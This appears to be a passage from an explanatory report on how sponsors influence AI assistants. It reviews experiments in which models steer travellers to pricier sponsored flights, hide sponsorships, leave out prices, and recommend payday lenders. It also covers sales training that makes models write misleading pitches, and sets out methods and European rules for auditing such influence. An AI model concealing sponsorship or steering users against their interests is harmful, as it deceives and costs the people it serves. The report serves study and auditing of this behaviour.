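| The answer describes both flights | Describing the sponsored one more warmly | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| The answer mentions a sponsored flight | Not saying that it is sponsored | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaving out the price | Qwen 3 Next 24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
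| The model can solve the user's problem itself | Also advertising a paid study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Recommending it | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% to 1% |

The rates for warm descriptions, undisclosed sponsorship and missing prices cover only answers that mentioned the sponsored flight.

In the first situation, the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of traveller and reasoning setting (whether the model reasons in writing before answering), and picked the sponsoring airlines at random. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Newer and larger models favoured the traveller more in the Claude and Gemini families, but less in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, so improving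 models won't necessarily solve the problem.

No model did well on every test. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight, but when it brought up a sponsored flight unasked, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never advertised the study service but usually recommended a payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt asked models to recommend the lender only when necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that recommended it was arguably not even following its instructions.

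Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so every model would have passed a test for lies alone.

### The traveller's wealth and the size of the commission

The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of travellers whose occupation and circumstances suggested they were well off, and to 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the wealthier travellers. The paper gives both 0% and 27% as its rate for poorer ones, but only 0% fits the model's overall average of 37%. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost the same. On average, reasoning raised the rate for wealthier travellers by 17.5 percentage points and lowered it for poorer ones by 9 points, though the decrease could be due to chance.

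To separate the traveller's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues told the models the traveller's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission rate, from 1% to 20%. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight before the traveller's cost and the commission are taken into account. β measures how strongly the model responds to the cost to the traveller, and γ how strongly it responds to the commission. An extra $700 is 70% of a traveller's wealth if they have $1,000 and 0.35% if they have $200,000, so a model with a high β recommends the more expensive flight mainly to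 rich travellers.

Most models had a high α and responded to the traveller's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. Even when the traveller could afford only the cheaper flight, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. When they didn't recommend it, they were sometimes serving the company's interest, reasoning that someone who can't afford a flight won't buy it.

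Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models whose interests to serve. When told to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but often still more than the instruction allowed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more under almost every version of the instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. A deployer therefore can't assume that a system prompt instruction to put customers first will override one about sponsors.

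### A replication with mixed agreement

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on two of the original models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. If every traveller followed the advice, they would each pay about $350 more on average than if they had all taken the cheaper flight. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier travellers, although the difference was statistically significant in only three.

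The replication also varied wealth and commission for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 100 trials for each combination:

| Commission | Traveller has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 points, and not in a consistent direction. Wealth had a much larger effect, but most of that effect appeared between $500 and $5,000, the range where the sponsored flight became affordable.

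I doubt that the two α values for GPT-3.5 Turbo are comparable, though Maier and colleagues present their 0.81 as a close match to the original 0.86. Their value is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%, while the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. If they are, the results differ by 17 points. The gap is larger for travellers who asked to book another airline, where GPT-3.5 Turbo brought up the sponsored flight in about 81% of the original trials but only 11% of the new ones. GPT-4o did so in 82% of the original trials and 79% of the new ones.

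Measuring this is difficult partly because another language model has to classify each answer. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 answers to three such models. GPT-4o classified 47% as recommending the sponsored flight, an open model 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%. The results differed even more on disclosure. GPT-4o classified 33% of all answers as concealing a sponsorship, while the open model classified 5% that way.

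Small errors in the setup mattered as much. In one early version, the judge ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. In another, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. The judge counted this as disclosure to the traveller and found concealment in only 3% of cases. Anyone certifying an assistant with such a test needs to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

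### What a traveller can do about it

Maier and colleagues also tested four short requests that a traveller could add to the question. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Added request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
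| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request, which combined a table with a rule to pick the cheapest flight, worked best. The rule alone did almost as well on the open models, so the table may have added little.

Wu and colleagues report how often models recommended the sponsored flight, whereas Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence subtracts how often the models would have recommended it with no sponsor. When travellers asked the models to disregard the sponsorship, the rate fell to 3.7%. This suggests that there would be little to subtract, and that the commercial instruction caused most of the sponsored-flight recommendations.

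A rule about price helps when price is the main difference between the options. If a traveller wants a quiet hotel and the assistant's descriptions already favour C, telling it to pick the hotel worth most to them doesn't help. The models in the test were also shown both flights. If a booking site passed only sponsored hotels to the assistant, a neutral table would compare only those.

Maier and colleagues don't expect such requests to help people in financial distress, who are in no position to compare offers. In their version of the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a keyword search that also catches answers advising against payday loans. The researchers put the error below 2% after reading 30 answers, which is too few to show that. Even if none of the 30 had advised against payday loans,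 up to about 10% of all answers could do so.

### Newer models and subtler steering

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested one of them, GPT-6 Sol, with simulated shoppers. The model asked each shopper one question. A separate recommender, which wasn't told who the sponsor was, then used the answer to choose between two products.

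In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other pair is much better on a third quality. The model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about the third quality can truthfully answer "comfort", and the recommender then picks the sponsored pair, which is worth 0.525 to that shopper, while the other pair is worth 0.760.

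GPT-6 Sol's questions changed none of the choices in 40 cases when the prompt only mentioned that the platform benefited from one product. When the prompt instructed it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the share of shoppers who got the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%. Twelve of the 40 shoppers ended up worse off, and none ended up better off.

The first result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models resist sponsors in general. The test was small, every case used the same template, and the model wrote questions rather than recommendations. The second result shows how a deployer could hide every commission from its recommender and still steer the recommendation by choosing what to ask the traveller beforehand.

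An assistant can also encounter other companies' advertising while shopping for a user. In *CAVEAT*'s (2026) simulated shop, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, bought the best product every time when there were no sponsored placements, but only 63.3% of the time when there were. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored position raised purchases of it from 0 to 48 out of 60. The commercial interest here was the shop's, not the deployer's, so removing revenue from the assistant's training objective wouldn't have helped.

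A visible sponsorship label can help the shopper. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, shopping agents were less likely to choose an item marked as sponsored. Wadi and Ma (2026) found that this effect weakens when the agent is told in its system prompt that it works for a booking platform.

### Do people notice?

Steering matters only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

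| How the system treated sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

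Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with the search page. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which they often described with warnings. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these warnings, or with blander descriptions of the other books. The researchers didn't vary these techniques separately, so they can't be sure which ones caused the increase.

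The label's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The groups with and without labels also took part about two weeks apart, which makes a small effect harder to judge. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a study in which users often failed to recognise advertisements in a chatbot's answers even when the answers disclosed them.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the model that rarely recommended payday lenders. So a model that resists a mild suggestion may still follow an explicit instruction to persuade. However, the sponsored books were no worse than the others, so the model had less reason to resist.

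For the same reason, the study shows a large influence without showing much harm. When readers could keep their book or take $1 instead, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among readers a chatbot had tried to persuade. Readers may have received a different book they liked equally well, as when the hotel assistant picks D over A. But the sponsors who pay the most could have worse or more expensive products, as C's owners do, and readers persuaded in the same way would then lose more.

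### Training a model to sell

All these experiments changed the prompt, whereas El and Zou (2025) changed the model's parameters in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write competing sales pitches for 1,024 electronic products listed on Amazon. Another language model simulated twenty customers with different personalities, who read two pitches for the same product, commented on them and chose one.

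In one training method, the model learned to imitate the pitches most customers preferred and the reasoning behind them. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products and had GPT-4o check each pitch against the original description.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
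|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one misleading pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone and the prompt had told the models to stay truthful. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained one's in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the sales gain wasn't limited to simulated customers.

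The paper's summary reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches in three rounds, and in two of them the rate was the same before and after training. Training made Qwen more misleading but barely increased its sales.

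The result for Llama was clearer with a second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar facts. After training on choices and comments, Llama won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were misleading rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Qwen won more often, but its rate of misleading pitches rose by only about 6%. In a separate test of social media posts with the original audience, the same method nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell. Training on sales or engagement can make a model more deceptive, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

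El and Zou's training included no penalty for misleading customers. They suggest using automatic checks during training to discourage it, but warn that no single check would catch every case. The constrained training methods used for harmful content could be adapted to keep the model from misrepresenting products more often than it did before this training.

To show that it had met that limit, a deployer would have to check about 36,000 pitches from each version, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%. That is practical when language models write and check the pitches, but a judge that misses a type of deception will miss it however many pitches it checks. Some model providers restrict what customers may train for. When El and Zou tried to train a model on election messages, OpenAI's service rejected the attempt, but they found no comparable restriction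 on training for sales.

### What prompts can show about a revenue term

Training with a revenue term could make a model favour sponsors even when its prompt doesn't tell it to. El and Zou's models became more misleading without being asked to mislead, and so did the models that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval.

Training a model on commissions should make it more likely to recommend a product when the commission is higher. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was only prompted, recommended the sponsored flight about as often at a 1% commission as at 20%, probably because the prompt asked it to favour sponsors and not to maximise income. The prompt experiments can't show how strongly a trained model would respond to the size of the commission.

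These experiments show that ordinary training for helpfulness doesn't reliably protect users, and that leading models can already write persuasive descriptions, play down alternatives and fail to mention a sponsorship. A revenue reward would only have to make a model use these skills more often. This is an inference, because none of the experiments trained an assistant on commissions.

Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended payday lenders, so a model can decline a harmful commercial request. But its developer presumably didn't train it to earn commissions from lenders. If a revenue term rewarded those recommendations, training would also strengthen the behaviour that safety training was meant to prevent, and the outcome would depend on how heavily revenue and safety were each weighted.

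### What the tests leave unknown about real products

Researchers wrote the commercial instructions in these experiments, and real deployers may write different ones or none. ChatGPT's advertising system doesn't give sponsors' bids to the model that answers, so the flight experiment doesn't represent it. The experiment is closer to an assistant on a travel or shopping site that earns more from some sellers than others. Such a site could add filters or put a "Sponsored" label beside the answer, and a test of the answer's text alone would miss the label. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that the label wouldn't weaken the persuasion much.

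Pouryousef and colleagues looked for real advertisements in the tools that assistants call for information, such as product searches. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 advertisements they collected, 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label. When the researchers could identify who placed an advertisement, it was usually the tool's operator, so the assistant's deployer might not know about it. The study examined the tools' replies, but not whether assistants repeated the advertisements or their labels to users.

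## How an outsider could check the claim

OpenAI says ChatGPT's answers stay "independent and unbiased" now that it carries advertisements. To check such a claim, a regulator or researcher first has to decide what it guarantees, because each possible guarantee needs a different test.

| Guarantee | What the tester changes | What the tester examines |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | The commissions, with everything else fixed | Whether the outputs change |
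| No harm or bounded harm | The model: the deployed one or one trained without the revenue term | Whether users end up worse off |
| No incentive | Nothing | The objective, the training data and the release criteria |

### Changing the commissions

To test whether commissions influence the hotel assistant's recommendations, an auditor collects real requests and runs each one many times. For each run, the auditor randomly picks one of two lists of commissions for hotels A, B and C, such as 1, 4 and 8 or 8, 4 and 1. The request, prices and reviews stay the same, so any change in the recommendations beyond chance comes from the commissions. Ordinary booking data wouldn't isolate this effect, because hotels that pay more also differ in other ways.

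The new commissions have to reach every part of the system that uses them, including the search that gathers hotels for the model. Some lists should also include commissions well above current rates, since the harm from a score of u + 0.5r doesn't show until C pays 14.

*A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) has a similar design, comparing a model's relevance scores for matched pairs of queries and advertisements from different retailers. Across 2,000 pairs, the average score ranged from 55.8% for one retailer to 60.7% for another. But the comparison varied the retailer and not the payment, so the gap could reflect what the model had learned about each company.

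An assistant can also name the same hotel every time but describe C more warmly when C pays more. An auditor can test for this by showing a judge two answers to the same request, one written under each commission list, and asking which was written when C paid more. If commissions have no influence, the judge will be right about half the time. About 194 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. The auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, but a judge who does no better than chance may have missed a real difference.

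### How many trials does a test need?

Suppose the assistant recommends C about half the time. The number of trials needed with each list of commissions is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the rate at which the assistant recommends C and δ is the smallest shift the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm when commissions have no effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a shift of size δ if there is one.

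If the assistant recommends C half the time (p = 0.5), detecting a 10-point shift takes about 392 trials per list. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 39,200, because a shift a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many trials. Rates near 50% require the most trials. If the assistant recommended C only 5% of the time, detecting a 1-point shift would take about 7,400 trials per list.

Suppose the auditor runs 392 trials per list and C is recommended equally often under both. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the commissions still runs from −7 to +7 percentage points. Moving 7% of travellers from A to C would cost travellers an average of 0.42 each, so the test limits how large the influence could be but doesn't rule it out. With 39,200 trials per list, the interval shrinks to 0.7 points either way, which still allows for up to 70,000 wrong recommendations in ten million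 bookings.

An average can also hide influence on a small group. If one traveller in ten is on business, and commissions shift the recommendation by 10 points for business travellers and not at all for anyone else, the average shift is 1 point. A test on everyone then needs 39,200 trials per list, while a test on business travellers alone needs 392. But an auditor who tests twenty groups separately has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, so the auditor needs to choose a few groups in advance or use a stricter threshold.

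Repeating each question also matters, because assistants often change their answers for no commercial reason. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews 117 real shopping questions three times each. When ChatGPT answered the same question twice, only about 18% of the products it named appeared in both answers. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products. Even so, an auditor who compared one answer from before a sponsorship deal with one from after it would probably find a difference whether or not the deal had any effect.

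### A preference already in the model

Suppose the deployer trained the assistant with commissions in the reward, and it now recommends C 60% of the time whatever commissions the auditor puts in the prompt. The measured influence is zero, and the assistant passes. The revenue term has affected the answers under both commission lists equally, so its effect cancels out of the comparison, and running more prompts would not reveal it.

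The auditor could swap the names of hotels A and C and leave every other fact unchanged. If the model still favours the hotel called C, it has a preference for the name. But that preference could come from past commissions or from flattering web pages in the training data, and the auditor can't tell which from the swap. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights similarly says that without access to the training data or fine-tuning, ChatGPT users can't check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour a product.

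To trace the preference to the revenue term, someone has to train a second model in the same way but without that term. One pair of models isn't enough, because two models trained with identical settings will differ a little by chance. Suppose the rate at which such models recommend C has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point effect of the revenue term then takes about six models of each kind, and a 1-point effect takes about 141. Asking each model more questions doesn't reduce these numbers. For a leading language model, only the deployer could pay for even the smaller test. An auditor might use much smaller models instead, but the revenue term could affect those differently.

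### Comparing what happens to users

A model trained without the revenue term is also the baseline for a no-harm guarantee. The deployer randomly assigns each traveller to one of the two models and later measures user value, for example with a survey about regret.

No such test can show that the loss is exactly zero, because chance variation leaves small losses within the confidence interval even if the revenue term does no harm. The auditor can therefore confirm only a bounded-harm guarantee, and should agree the limit with the deployer before seeing any results. If user value has a standard deviation of 2 and the limit is an average loss of 0.1, the test needs about 6,300 travellers in each group for a harmless assistant to have an 80% chance of passing.

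A deployer could make its assistant look better by running a small test and reporting "no significant difference". With 50 travellers in each group, the test would miss an average loss of 0.5 about three times in four. The auditor should ask whether the data rule out an average loss above the limit, and fail the assistant if they don't. Even a large test measures only the average loss, so it can't show how many travellers the revenue term hurt.

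An outsider can't run this test alone, because the baseline model exists only if the deployer trains it. A regulator could require the deployer to keep a small random group of users on the baseline model, much as Facebook keeps a group that sees no advertisements in its feed.

### Inspecting the objective

A no-incentive guarantee is about what the deployer rewards, so the auditor has to read the reward formula and any constraints on it, such as a quota of travellers for C. The auditor also needs the data that trained the reward model, the instructions to annotators, and the measures the company uses to choose which version to release. Proxies for revenue, such as a bonus for return visits, are easy to miss.

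Reading the training objective may not settle whether the claim is true. Two experts with access to Trivago's algorithm disagreed about how much payments mattered. A reward model is a trained network, so the auditor also has to test it. One test is to give it pairs of answers that would serve the traveller equally well, where only one earns a commission, and see whether it scores that one higher.

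The auditor can check the stated release criteria against the deployer's record. Suppose a deployer has released ten versions, each chosen from five candidates, and says it judged them on user value alone. If income and user value were unrelated among the candidates, it would pick the top earner about twice by chance. If it picked the top earner eight times, the stated criteria would be hard to believe. Where the better candidates also tend to earn more, the auditor should look only at releases where the top earner was not the candidate with the most user value.

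### What outsiders found in ChatGPT

Researchers outside a company rarely get any of this access. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains that most auditors can see only the outputs because of legal limits and because platforms don't cooperate. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes a common approach, the sock-puppet audit, in which software poses as users and researchers record what the system shows them. To get realistic results, the researchers often have to hide that the accounts are fake, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) treats anti-fraud law as an obstacle to such work.

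The largest academic study of ChatGPT's advertising, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), used this method to analyse who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost tiers. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, or about 2.8 per hundred conversations. Advertisements were most common after requests for product recommendations, appearing in 10% to 14% of sessions, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues.

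Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an account with a median income $50,000 higher than another's had about 0.36 times the odds. The study doesn't show why, and it isn't evidence that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose.

The researchers found no significant link with race, but warned that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Income and race vary between accounts, and there were only 91 accounts, so the large number of conversations helps less than it seems to. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) has the same limitation. It used 24 automated TikTok accounts to test whether the price of a user's phone, as a proxy for income, affects the advertisements they see. If half of 24 accounts have expensive phones, a test can reliably detect a difference between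 the two groups only if it is larger than about 1.1 times the standard deviation across accounts.

The ChatGPT study also found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers. This supports what OpenAI says about the layout, but not its claim that the answers are independent of advertising. The researchers could change the account and the prompt, but not an advertiser's bid, and they had no version of ChatGPT developed without an interest in advertising revenue for comparison. If that interest had affected ChatGPT's training, every account would have received the affected answers.

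SE Ranking's commercial study, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, comes a little closer to testing the answers. It found that the advertiser was missing from the answer's cited sources in 96.37% of placements. That fits OpenAI's claim, but we can't tell whether advertising influenced the other 3.63% without knowing how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. Counting citations also misses any answer that recommends a company without citing its website.

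### Two tests an outsider could run now

Free users of ChatGPT can turn off advertisements, so researchers could open several hundred free accounts, turn advertisements off in a random half, and ask every account the same travel questions. They could then compare how often the answers in each half recommend Booking.com, which placed 62.57% of the travel advertisements that SE Ranking saw. This would test whether showing advertisements changes the answers. If both halves use the same model, the test would not detect a preference that OpenAI had already trained into that model.

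Researchers could also buy advertisements themselves, as they have for other audits. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems*, Matias, Hounsel and Feamster (2021) had volunteers post 477 computer-generated advertisements to test how Facebook and Google enforced their rules on political advertising, and found systematic errors. To test a model for favouritism, researchers could run a campaign for a real product on randomly chosen days and compare how often the model's answers mention the product on those days and on other days. This would vary the payment directly, which simulated users can't do. But a researcher's budget is small, so the test could miss favouritism towards a company that spends millions.

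Both tests should use the website or app that consumers use, rather than the API, through which software developers send requests to a model. The API is easier to test, but it can give different results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put each question to ChatGPT's website and immediately afterwards sent it to the API. On average, only 12% of the source sites appeared in both answers. The website also didn't show users who weren't logged in which model had written the answer.

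Through the API, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 37 pages per question, but its answers cited about three. An auditor who sees only the cited pages can't tell whether money affected which pages the system found.

### What European law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and to explain why some matter more than others. If commissions are among the most significant criteria, a booking platform has to say so, but it doesn't have to publish the weight λ.

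The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 deals with payment more directly. It requires marketplaces, booking sites and search engines to describe their main ranking parameters. If businesses can pay, directly or indirectly, to improve their ranking, the description must explain the ways they can pay and the effect on ranking. Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, so it may no longer apply.

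An auditor can learn from such descriptions that a revenue term exists, which helps in choosing what to test. A traveller learns much less from them, because an operator can truthfully write that payments affect the site's ranking whether they change one recommendation in a thousand or most of them.

The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It is the first generative AI service in this group, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The duty to publish recommender parameters applies to online platforms, so it may not cover a service that the Commission treats as a search engine. Three other duties apply, and each could help an auditor.

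The first is a public archive of advertisements. It must show who paid for each one, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached, but not the price. Researchers could use it to check whether ChatGPT recommends a brand more often while the brand is advertising. But companies often advertise when they launch a product, and a launch also brings press coverage that could affect the answers.

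An archive also can't include promotions that nobody has identified as advertising. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six simulated TikTok accounts that differed in age group and interest. The adult account interested in fitness received 301 formally labeled advertisements, and the minor's account received none. But the minors' accounts still received promotional videos that matched their interests and lacked proper disclosure. Similarly, if a commission moves a hotel up a ranking and the deployer doesn't count the higher position as an advertisement, an archive could omit it.

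Second, the company must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, and OpenAI's promise of independent answers is not in itself one of those duties. An auditor could therefore approve the company without testing the answers for commercial influence, unless OpenAI or the Commission treats such influence as one of the "systemic risks" that the company must assess. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that systemic risks include risks to online shoppers.

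The third duty is to provide access to data. Regulators can require a very large service to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, although the company may object that the data would reveal trade secrets. With the hotel assistant's logs, researchers could see which hotels it recommended and what commission each one paid. But they couldn't change the commissions to test whether the recommendations changed too.

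### What access inside the company would add

Qiu and Mei argue that a trustworthy system should let someone estimate how an answer would have differed without the commercial intervention. An auditor inside the company could do this by rerunning last month's requests with every commission set to zero and measuring the share of recommendations that changed. Some recommendations may change even when the same requests run twice at the original commissions, so the auditor would subtract that share before publishing the result.

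For the hotel assistant with λ = 1, every recommendation changes from C to A, so the figure is 100%. With λ = 0.5 it is zero at the current commissions, so the auditor should repeat the exercise with higher commissions. Travellers would learn more from this figure than from λ. Publishing it wouldn't reveal the algorithm, but neither European law requires publication.

Inside access would also let the auditor confirm that the model under test is the one users get. On unannounced days, the auditor can compute a short digital fingerprint of the tested model's file and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service. The prompts, search tools and filters around the model need the same check, because a deployer can change a recommendation by editing any of them. The auditor would have to return after each significant update, because the deployer can retrain the model the week after an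 audit.
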